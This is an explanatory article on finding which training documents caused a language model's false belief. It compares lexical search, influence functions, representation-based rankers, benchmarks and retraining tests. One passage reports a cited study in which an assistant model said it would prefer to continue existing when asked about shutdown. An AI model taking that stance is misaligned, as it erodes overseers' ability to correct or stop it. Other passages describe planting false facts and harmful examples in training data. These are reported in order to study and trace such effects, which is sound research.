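The three researchers, from Queensland University of Technology, tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving them snippets from the 1950s papers and looking at how each model continued the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, from 2020, produced it consistently, and the error was still there in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase. The team then compared what was publicly known about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase had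 most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

That last step was an inference. The team did not search Common Crawl, which runs to millions of gigabytes, and Freethink notes that they could identify it only because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed it. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so the data may not fully explain the difference between the two. Searching the actual training files could settle this and show whether the models were trained on the old scans, the Iranian papers or both.

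The test also cannot distinguish a false belief from memorization, because a model that continues a passage from a badly scanned paper with the words in the scan may simply remember the passage. If the model held a false belief, the error would turn up in other tasks too, for example when a user asks which kinds of electron microscopy exist. The phrase does appear in recent papers, which would suggest that the error turns up in other tasks if chatbots were used to write them, but nobody has shown that they were.

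Removing the phrase is harder than finding it. A filter could delete every document that contains the three words, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also delete their own article, which explains the error. A model trained on the filtered data might never produce the phrase, but it also couldn't tell a user that the phrase is nonsense. A similar filter would be worse for the Sydney belief, because it would delete many of the pages that correct the mistake. Filtering also can't fix models that have already been trained. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was "content" with the wording in one paper and later issued a correction, but the number of sources keeps growing, and any uncorrected paper can end up in the next crawl.

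### Documents that support an answer and documents that resemble it

The travel guide in the BM25 example scored highest because it shared words with the query, although it didn't contain the false claim. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often search methods make this mistake. They created 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist, and wrote five short questions about each article. They also added paraphrases, which stated the same facts in different words, and anti-documents, which kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

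They then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on this collection and asked them the questions. Some prompts asked the question plainly, and others disguised it by replacing words, adding a role-play, surrounding it with irrelevant text or asking indirectly. Each search method then ranked the documents based on the model's answer, and it succeeded if at least one of the top ten supported that answer.

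The best of eleven ordinary search methods succeeded in 37.3% of cases on average. These methods measured shared wording or compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. BM25 was not among them. The team's own ranker, ScoringModel, reached 52.2%. It turns the answer and each document into a list of numbers, using the target model's hidden states and text embeddings, and measures how similar they are. Training minimizes

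loss = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D)) ]

where s is the similarity score, r the answer and D⁺ a document that supports it. The sum runs over documents that don't, including the anti-documents. The loss falls when the supporting document scores higher than its look-alikes, so the ranker learns to tell the two apart. On articles it had not trained on, it beat the best ordinary method in 41 of 45 combinations of model and prompt type.

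A second method, SteerFuse, needs no such training. It averages the target model's hidden states as the model processes a document, then checks whether the average points towards the words of the answer. The method succeeded in 42.3% of cases when combined with ordinary text similarity.

Despite these gains, even the better method failed almost half the time, in a collection tiny by pretraining standards. ScoringModel also needs hundreds or thousands of training answers with known sources, and the developer of the Sydney model has none. Running a model over 3.2 billion documents to collect hidden states would also take a great deal of compute. The practical use is probably to rerank a few thousand documents found by a lexical search. This would move the travel guide down the list but could not recover a paraphrase that the lexical search had missed. The ranking also doesn't show which documents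 caused an answer, because a document can support an answer that the model learned elsewhere.

### Searching without the training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to work with substitutes. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used Common Crawl, a web archive, to check whether models had seen the questions of common tests in training. The paper's reason for this choice is that the archive made up over 80% of the training data of GPT-3 and of Meta's LLaMA. The researchers searched only the years in which a developer could have collected the data. For Mistral 7B, whose developer gave no dates, that meant 2017 to its release in 2023. Because the archive grows by about 20 terabytes a month, they first used Bing to find which test questions were online word for word, which cut the material to 2.5 terabytes.

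Anyone could search Common Crawl for false statements about Sydney, but a model may not have trained on the pages they find. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI companies' web crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 of these pages in 2025. The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus made of filtered Common Crawl pages. The two crawls they checked had captured 36 maze pages, but only one appeared among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. This agrees with their estimate that FineWeb's filters keep 3% of such pages. The page that got through was gibberish, yet the language filter had rated it English with a confidence of 0.985. A well-written page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia would presumably pass such filters much more easily.

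An outsider can also test older and newer versions of a model, as the Queensland team did, to narrow down when an error appeared. If a fully open model such as Olmo makes the same error, the outsider can search its training data, and similar pages may well have gone into closed models too. These steps don't identify a document in the closed corpus, but the developer could do so without publishing anything. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, told VentureBeat that companies with private data can run the tool internally. An outsider can help most by sending the developer a list of exact phrases to search for, with the dates of the first model versions that produced the error.

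## Estimating which training examples produced the belief

A lexical search may find a thousand posts that call Sydney the capital of Australia, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, changed the model. Training data attribution uses the model to score each training example by how much it contributed to an answer. The direct way to get these scores would be to retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out. An influence function instead estimates the effect of leaving an example out from the gradients of a single trained model.

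### What if this example had a little more weight?

Influence functions come from statistics, where Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The derivation starts from the training objective. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N examples:

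J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimize becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best weights move by some small amount Δθ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights must satisfy

∇J(θ + Δθ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δθ) = 0

The gradient ∇J was zero at the old weights. Over a small move it changes by about H Δθ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. The gradient of the single example changes too, but ε is already small, so that change hardly matters. What remains is H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, or

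Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This gives the change in the weights. To get the change in an answer, let q be the query, here the word "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". Its loss changes by ∇L(q, θ) · Δθ. A lower loss makes "Sydney" more probable, so it is convenient to drop the minus sign and let a positive score mean that the example supports the answer:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

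Dividing the score by N gives a predicted value for how much the query's loss would fall if the training data contained one more copy of the example. Removing a copy should raise the loss by the same amount. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign, so comparing scores from different papers requires checking which sign convention each one uses.

The first part of the formula, the query gradient, describes which changes to the weights would make the model more or less likely to answer "Sydney". The last part, the document gradient, describes which changes would help the model predict the training document. If the two point the same way, training on the document makes the answer more likely. The Hessian in the middle measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move. High curvature in a direction means that moving the weights that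 way would worsen the model's predictions on much of the other training data. The inverse Hessian therefore shrinks movements in those directions and leaves larger ones in directions that affect these predictions little.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the query gradient is (2, 1), and the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Document A's gradient is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 2).

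| Document | Plain dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 · 2 + 1 · 0 = 4 | 2 · 2/4 + 1 · 0/1 = 1 |
| B | 2 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2 | 2 · 0/4 + 1 · 2/1 = 2 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, but influence ranks B first because A mainly affects a weight that other documents constrain, so the weight moves only a quarter as far. With 1,000 training examples, one more copy of B would lower the loss on "Sydney" by about 0.002, raising its probability only from 0.55 to 0.551.

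### Assumptions that large models break

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has reached it. A large model has so many weights that many different settings fit the data about equally well. The curvature is then zero in some directions, so H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute and to avoid overfitting. The gradient at that point isn't zero, and some curvatures may be negative, in which case the formula can make a helpful document appear harmful.

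To fix this, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature before inverting. This makes the calculation possible but changes the scores. In the example, A now scores 4/(4 + λ) and B scores 2/(1 + λ). When λ is 0.1, B still leads by 1.82 to 0.98, but when λ is above 2, A leads, as it did under the plain dot product.

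Following earlier work by Juhan Bae and others, Grosse and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of how the weights would respond to one example if a penalty kept both the weights and the model's outputs close to their current values. This is a narrower question than the original one, and they expect it to miss larger reorganizations that happen during training. They checked their estimates against this narrower question and left open how well it describes real training.

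Because the gradients come from the end of training, they can also mix up what the model learned from the data with what it knew before. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, try to correct for this in fine-tuning. They compute the scores after each pass through the data, average them, and subtract the score that the same example gets in the base model:

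corrected score = average over passes of influence(z, q) − influence in the base model

This version leaves out the Hessian for simplicity. In tests that traced planted errors back to fine-tuning data, the method reached an average AUC of 91.64%. AUC is the probability that a true source ranks above a randomly chosen other example, so 50% is chance. The correction needs a model from before the suspected exposure. If the Sydney belief came from pretraining, the developer would have to use an early checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

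### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries. Each document's gradient has 8 billion numbers, and there may be hundreds of millions of documents. To reduce the computation, the developer multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then takes the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. The other ways to reduce it are approximations.

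EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, treats the layers of the model as independent. For each layer, it approximates the curvature using two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 32 million between them. The approximation is accurate only if the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated, so EK-FAC corrects it by keeping the main directions found from the small tables and measuring the curvature along each of them again. Even with these smaller tables, the team covered only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

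TRAK shrinks the gradients first. It multiplies each one by a random table that turns billions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then estimates curvature from the shrunken gradients φ themselves:

score = (1 − p̄) · φ(q)ᵀ (Σ φ(z) φ(z)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ(d)

The sum runs over the training documents, I is the identity matrix, and p̄ is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of document d. The factor 1 − p̄ lowers the score of documents that the model already predicts well.

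*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024; not the Chang and colleagues who measured how models forget facts) introduces TrackStar, which combines several of these ideas. TrackStar divides each part of a gradient by its typical size, shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length 1. The curvature correction also uses gradients from the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything all the questions share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

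Scaling to length 1 matters because long or repetitive documents have large gradients. In the two-weight example, a long page with the gradient (6, 0) would have an influence of 3, higher than A or B. After TrackStar's correction and scaling, all three score 0.71. This removes the long page's unfair advantage, but it also removes B's real advantage.

These steps let Chang and colleagues score all 365 million documents used to train a model with 8 billion weights, without first filtering them by the words they contain. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, and a developer can reuse them for every new query.

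Representation-based methods avoid most of this by comparing hidden states. The simplest, RepSim, gives a document a high score if its hidden state resembles the query's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, add some information about learning. Their method, RepT, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and joins it to a gradient at the first token of the response. This gradient describes how the hidden state, rather than the weights, would have to change to make the response more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined lists for a training example and the wrong answer:

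score = cos([h(z), g(z)], [h(q), g(q)])

On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, RepT took 0.37 hours and a standard influence function took 20 hours. But RepT and RepSim measure only resemblance, so they don't estimate what would happen if an example had more or less weight in training.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

*Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek et al., 2022) introduced a way to test attribution methods on facts. The task, fact tracing, is to find the training examples behind a model's factual statement. Some examples are known to state the fact, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. BM25, which scores examples only by the words they share with the statement, did better on this test than the influence methods.

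The next year, Grosse and colleagues found influential documents that a word search would have missed. They asked an assistant model whether it consented to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential documents merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential document was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was also spread over many documents, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of them.

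In the same work, a document had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. A post that begins "The capital of Australia, Sydney" should therefore influence the answer to "The capital of Australia is", while a post that says "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may get a score close to zero. The second post could still influence the answer to the reversed question on the test panel, "Of which country, if any, is Sydney the capital?" A developer who scores documents against prompts in only one direction will miss some of the sources.

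Chang and colleagues measured how texts that state a fact differ from texts that influence the model's answer about it. They took 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and used each method to pick ten texts per fact, first from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then from the model's entire training data, a filtered web collection called C4. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single chosen text and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Gecko in the table compares text embeddings and does not use the model under study.

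| Method | Wikipedia: top ten include a text stating the fact | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: top ten include a text stating the fact | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41% | 85% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79% | 0.31% | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% | 52% | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko found far more texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar picked had more than twice the effect on the answer. Sentences known to state the fact also had less effect than TrackStar's picks, raising the answer's probability by only 0.52%. The comparison favours TrackStar somewhat, because it measures the effect of a single training step, which is close to what a gradient score predicts. It also measures a text's effect on a finished model, which may differ from the text's effect during the original training.

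Many of the influential documents that don't state the fact supply part of an answer. When the model was asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential document was about a professor whose first name was Alemayehu. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but it may have been guessing from an Ethiopian name. For a question about another person's native language, the top document gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Overall, 62% of the documents contained at least part of the answer's name. A few results were noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top document was a podcast announcement about comics and nineties nostalgia.

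For facts that were moderately common in the training data, close to 40% of the examples TrackStar picked stated the fact. This share rose with model size and training time, so in stronger models, the examples that influence a belief may more often be ones that state it. The share fell for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned these facts early and that their gradients have since become small.

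They also traced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the ten documents supported the answer. Many of these answers turned out to be acceptable. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the answer key said Australia, but both countries have one. Most of the other documents matched only part of the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from related facts. Applied to the Sydney belief, the same method might return pages about Sydney's government, the capitals of other countries and famous buildings in Australia. That result could mean either that the model inferred the falsehood or that the method missed the real sources.

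### The CATT benchmark

With real training data, nobody knows for certain which documents a model learned a fact from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented facts that appear nowhere else and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on them. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) changes one property of the training data at a time.

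The first of its two tasks teaches invented functions that always return the same value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, ranging from tutorials to cheat sheets. A typical document explains in about 140 words that the function f2 returns v2 for every number, where both names are new tokens. The test question is "The output of f2(67) is", a phrasing the documents never use. The second task teaches rules for sorting objects, for example that luggage with a red strap goes to a queue called Birch and other luggage goes to one called Cedar. Its test questions use new nouns, such as "valise" for "suitcase", and new combinations of properties.

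In the main experiments, the model learned 50 facts, each from between 1 and 50 documents. Some versions of the function task added one distractor for every real document. A distractor has the same form as the question and the same answer, but is about another function, as in "The output of g2(41) is v2". The equivalent for the running example would be "The capital of New South Wales is Sydney".

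If a fact has 50 documents, for example, the score is the share of them that appear in the first 50 results. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The table shows scores on the function task, averaged over several training runs. "Gradient dot product" is the version without a Hessian.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
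|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The decline from 1 to 50 documents suggests that a widespread falsehood would be hard to trace, since a belief like the Sydney one could have thousands of sources. Two details make the result less discouraging. All models trained for about the same number of steps, so a model with one document per fact saw each document 200 times, while a model with 50 saw each only 4 times. Each document therefore mattered less as the number of documents grew. TRAK's score also fell partly because it shrank the gradients so much. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of the usual 4,000, its score with 50 documents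 was 0.51 rather than 0.07.

On the sorting task, no gradient method scored above 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.00 throughout. The number of facts affected most methods' scores less than the number of documents did, although EK-FAC's score fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the model learned 100 functions instead of 50.

BM25 did so well because the benchmark's relevant documents are easy to identify by their words. A token such as "f2" appears only in documents about that function, and each sorting rule has its own set of property words. But "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" appear together on many pages that don't contain the false claim, such as the travel guide in the previous section. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favors BM25 and call for tests where shared words are not a reliable shortcut. They also note that BM25 trails influence methods on some other benchmarks, such as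 DATE-LM.

### Why log-odds and top tokens help

To find out why the gradient methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, and the standard methods had given them little weight. One reason is the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token, the usual loss is −log p. The negative log-odds are −log[p / (1 − p)], and the two gradients differ only by a factor:

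gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds

The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by one minus the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, and 0.7, or 70 times as large, for a filler word with a probability of 0.3. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the words that state it count towards the score. This may also be why TrackStar found fewer supporting documents for the most common facts. Using the gradient of the log-odds instead removes the factor.

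The second reason is that averaging over tokens favors short documents. Suppose a 240-token document has three relevant tokens that each score 1, and a 12-token distractor has one token that scores 0.5. All other tokens score 0. Averaged over all tokens, the document scores 0.0125 and the distractor 0.042. Averaged over only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the document scores 0.3 and the distractor 0.05. The real documents and distractors were about these lengths, and the difference caused much of the damage from distractors. With log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99, averaged over the different numbers of documents.

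For the plain dot product with 50 documents and distractors, counting only the top ten tokens raised the score from 0.01 to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the two changes together added between 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) and 72 (for the plain dot product). In a removal test on real facts, log-odds also helped, but the choice of tokens made little difference.

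TRAK already used log-odds, but its factor of 1 − p̄ cancelled the benefit. The model predicted the distractors less well than the real documents, so the factor was about 0.2 for the distractors and under 0.01 for the real documents. As a result, a distractor ranked first for every question. Chang and colleagues had also tried log-odds and found that the usual loss worked better. They attribute much of TRAK's failure in their own tests to its correcting for probability once per document instead of once per token, which is consistent with the newer result.

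The improved methods still have limits. On the sorting task, EK-FAC's score rose from 0.19 to only 0.55. TrackStar barely improved when there were distractors, but Yu and colleagues ran it without two of its corrections, one based on the test questions and one based on typical gradient sizes, so this was not a full test of the method. Fine-tuning also damaged the models, lowering their accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. This makes it doubtful that they represent a model that learned its facts in ordinary pretraining.

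CATT counts a document as correct only if it states the fact, but distractors could also influence the model's answer. For example, training on "The output of g2(41) is v2" could make a model more likely to answer "v2" to a question of the same form. A method that ranks this distractor highly would then be identifying a real influence, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The same applies to "The capital of New South Wales is Sydney", which is true but could still strengthen the false belief.

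### Near-perfect results on planted errors

RepT's results look much better. Li and colleagues mixed 900 ordinary fine-tuning examples with 100 that contained a planted error. The error replaced silver with sodium in one version and Canada with Korea in the other. After training, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights repeated the error on 78 to 87% of related questions. The team then traced each wrong answer to training examples. Of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest, 88 to 98% contained the planted error, depending on the model and the error. The figure was 28 to 43% for a standard influence function, and would be 10% for examples picked at random.

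RepT can also score single tokens. When a model answered that element 47 is "Na", the symbol for sodium, the highest-scoring tokens in the training examples were also "Na". A developer could use these scores to correct one word and keep the rest of the example.

The same team had already questioned the standard approach in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which compared three gradient methods with RepSim. In one test, they hid 20 harmful examples among many more harmless ones and used each method to find the example most responsible for a harmful answer. For a Llama model, the gradient methods picked a harmful example in 0.1 to 7.3% of cases, and RepSim did so in 97.7%.

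Li and colleagues give three explanations, the first of which is damping. If the constant λ is large compared with the curvatures, every direction gets nearly the same correction, and the influence function becomes a plain dot product, as in the two-weight example. They support this with simulated matrices and by observing that methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results. The explanation probably applies to the methods they tested, which did not include EK-FAC or TRAK. But a well-estimated Hessian can help a great deal. In CATT, EK-FAC used almost no damping and averaged 0.59 on the function task without distractors, compared with 0.07 for the plain dot product.

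Their second explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't settle at a clear minimum, so the gradients are unstable. This agrees with the broken assumptions described above. The third is that changes in the weights don't correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the weights about as far as fine-tuning on harmful data, though only the harmful data undid the model's safety training. But that comparison covers only distance, and an influence score also depends on the direction the weights moved, so the result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it seems.

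### Why the results differ

Results conflict most clearly for RepSim, which was nearly perfect in one study and close to useless in CATT. This is probably because the texts were easier to tell apart in the first study. A harmful request and a recipe for recycling paper are different kinds of text, and hidden states reflect that difference well. In CATT, all the documents are about similar functions, and the distractors resemble the question most. When distractors were present, RepSim ranked them above the real documents almost every time.

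RepT's test was closer to the easy case. The planted examples were all about one subject, shared one wrong answer and stood out from unrelated instructions. The data contained no set of correct statements about silver, and no true sentences that mentioned sodium in the same form. Li and colleagues also didn't compare RepT with BM25, which might have found the examples from the words "silver" and "Na". RepT may do well on harder tests, since it uses gradients as well as hidden states, but CATT did not include it. RepT also relies on the boundary between prompt and response in fine-tuning examples. An ordinary web page has no such boundary, so a developer would have to choose where to split each page.

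A method's accuracy also depends on what proportion of the examples are sources. In RepT's test, 1 in 10 examples was a source. In CATT, it was 1 in 50, or 1 in 100 with distractors. In the Wikipedia test by Chang and colleagues, each fact had an average of 2.5 supporting sentences among 19.6 million. They ran TRAK on this task with only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had done, and then with all the sentences. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.401 to 0.001.

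Finally, the studies measure success differently. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues score a method on whether it finds texts that state the claim or belong to the right group. Chang and colleagues also measure how a text affects the model, and on that measure the ranking of BM25 and TrackStar reverses. A developer who wants to correct false pages needs documents that state the falsehood, so BM25 followed by a human check is the better choice. To prevent the next model from learning the belief, the developer needs to find the texts that influence the model, which may include entirely true pages.

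### Scoring candidates for the Sydney belief

Most developers don't have the computing power to estimate the influence of every training document. In CATT, computing EK-FAC and two simpler scores for 5,000 documents and 200 questions took 39 hours on one data-center chip, while BM25, a lexical search method, took seconds on an ordinary processor. A developer can therefore use a lexical search to choose a few thousand candidates and score only those. If the candidates include only posts that call Sydney the capital, the developer will miss any influential documents that don't. Useful additions are accurate pages about Sydney and Canberra, pages about the capitals of other countries, and a random sample for comparison.

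The query also needs some thought. A page about Australian politics may make both "Sydney" and "Canberra" more likely, without favouring the false answer. The developer can cancel out this shared part by replacing the query's loss with

log P("Canberra" | question) − log P("Sydney" | question)

which is the belief measure from the first section. Like the loss on "Sydney", it falls as the model comes to favour the false answer. Wu and colleagues use a similar contrast between answers, following earlier work on tracing hallucinations. A positive score now means that a document favours Sydney over Canberra, and a negative score that it favours Canberra. The developer should score several wordings in both directions, with log-odds and with different numbers of top tokens, since nobody knows the right number for real data.

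Posts that state the falsehood are good candidates for the cause of the belief if they score far above the random sample in every wording. If pages about Paris and Tokyo score just as high, the model may have inferred the belief from facts about other capitals.

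## Testing the suspected sources by removing them and retraining

A post that calls Sydney the capital of Australia may get a high influence score even if it made no difference, because the model could have learned the same thing from other posts. Counterfactual retraining tests this directly by training the model again without the suspected examples and running the test panel on the new model.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of cause that suits this test. A property of the training data causes a behavior if changing only that property measurably changes the behavior. The behavior can have other causes, and it doesn't have to disappear.

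### Designing the test

Any retrained model differs somewhat from the original, so the developer needs three models for comparison. One is retrained on unchanged data, one without as many random documents as there are suspected sources, and one without the documents that a lexical search ranks highest. Each version needs several runs with different seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The table gives illustrative results for the direct question about Australia's capital, with five runs per row.

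| Documents removed | Average share of "Sydney" answers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 5 points |
| 1,000 at random | 54% | 5 points |
| 1,000 ranked highest by BM25 | 38% | 6 points |
| 1,000 ranked highest by influence | 31% | 6 points |

The effect of the influential documents is the difference from random removal, which is 23 points. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n runs of each kind, its standard error is

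√(s₁² / n + s₂² / n) = √(25/5 + 36/5) ≈ 3.5

so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 7-point lead of the influence ranking over BM25 has a standard error of 3.8, which is too large to say which ranking is better.

Training results can vary a lot even without a new seed. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's early training from the same weights, with the same data in the same order. They tested the repeats only on questions the original model had answered correctly. The repeats answered only 78 to 90% of these correctly, depending on the model and the question set. The team attributes this to splitting the training across many processors. If a developer removes some posts, retrains once and sees the belief disappear, the change may therefore be due to random variation rather than the removal.

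The same experiments show why the comparison should include lexical search. Replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest for a set of questions lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points, compared with 4 to 30 points for documents found by an embedding search.

Deciding how much to remove is harder. For facts such as the capital of France, Nadkarni and colleagues first took a stretch of training and replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which affected 0.5 to 4.7% of documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always naming the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but affected 17 to 44% of documents. For the Sydney belief, that would mean removing nearly everything about Sydney or Australia, which would reveal little about which pages were responsible. A better plan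 is to remove 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 suspected documents and measure how the belief changes. Replacing the removed documents with unrelated ones keeps the amount of training the same.

### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Repeating a large model's pretraining 20 times, as the table would require, is too expensive. The developer can instead run the test panel on saved checkpoints to find the stage in which the belief appeared, and repeat only that stage. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes this approach for a harmful behavior that emerged when OLMo 2 trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire ranked the pairs, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped the two answers in each, and repeated the stage. It also repeated the stage with the original data for comparison.

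If the belief arose in pretraining, the developer can restart from a late checkpoint, but this tests only the documents that the model saw after that checkpoint. For fine-tuning data, the developer can use less compute by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. Using a smaller model takes even less compute, but that model may have acquired the belief differently or not at all.

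Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, UnTrac, takes the finished model and trains it on a suspected dataset in reverse, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It then measures the effect on a set of test answers q:

influence = Σ [L(q, weights after unlearning) − L(q, weights before)]

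If the loss on "Sydney" rises, the dataset supported that answer. UnTrac needs a separate run for each dataset, but a variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test answers once and then measures how much the loss on each training dataset rises.

Isonuma and Titov checked both methods against the results of retraining a 125-million-weight model without each of its eight pretraining datasets in turn. On one of the tests, a set of questions with false answers called TruthfulQA, the correlation with the retraining results was 0.31 for UnTrac and 0.58 for UnTrac-Inv when the datasets were equally large, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With datasets of different sizes, it was 0.25 and 0.36. Such correlations might help a developer choose which dataset to examine first, but they are too weak to establish what caused a belief.

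For a single false belief, unlearning has a further problem. Reverse training on a post that says "Sydney is the capital of Australia" makes that sentence less probable whether or not the model learned it from that post. Ai2's *Olmo capability tracing* made Olmo 3 unlearn the literary documents with the most influence on its social reasoning, and its score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because random documents generally don't state the false belief. A stricter comparison would be to write new posts that state the falsehood and unlearn those. If unlearning them weakens the belief as much as unlearning the real posts does, the test gives no information about where the belief came from.

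### A planted error: Canada instead of Italy

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, planted false facts, traced them, and then tried to remove them by retraining. They collected facts whose answers were among 20 chosen names and terms, such as "Microsoft" and "piano". In half of the training examples for each answer, they replaced it with the same wrong one. For instance, they replaced Italy with Canada, so one example stated that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. A model then completed the test prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", which was not in the training data, with "Canada".

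The full training set had 5,473 examples, 3,000 of them unrelated to the chosen answers. After fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues selected the test questions to which a model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. They then removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each planted error, retrained, and asked the questions again. The table shows how often the planted answer came back. LESS is another method that compares gradients.

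| Ranking method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

The 1.0% is hard to interpret because the results include neither random removal nor retraining on unchanged data. Each error had about 60 altered examples on average, so removing ten left most of them in place. The models had also been inconsistent before the removal, with Pythia giving the planted answer to only 9% of all test questions and the largest Llama to 44%. Since the retest used only the questions on which the error had been most stable, some of the drop would probably have occurred even if nothing had been removed. The differences between the methods are more informative, especially the gap between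 1% and 27% in the largest model.

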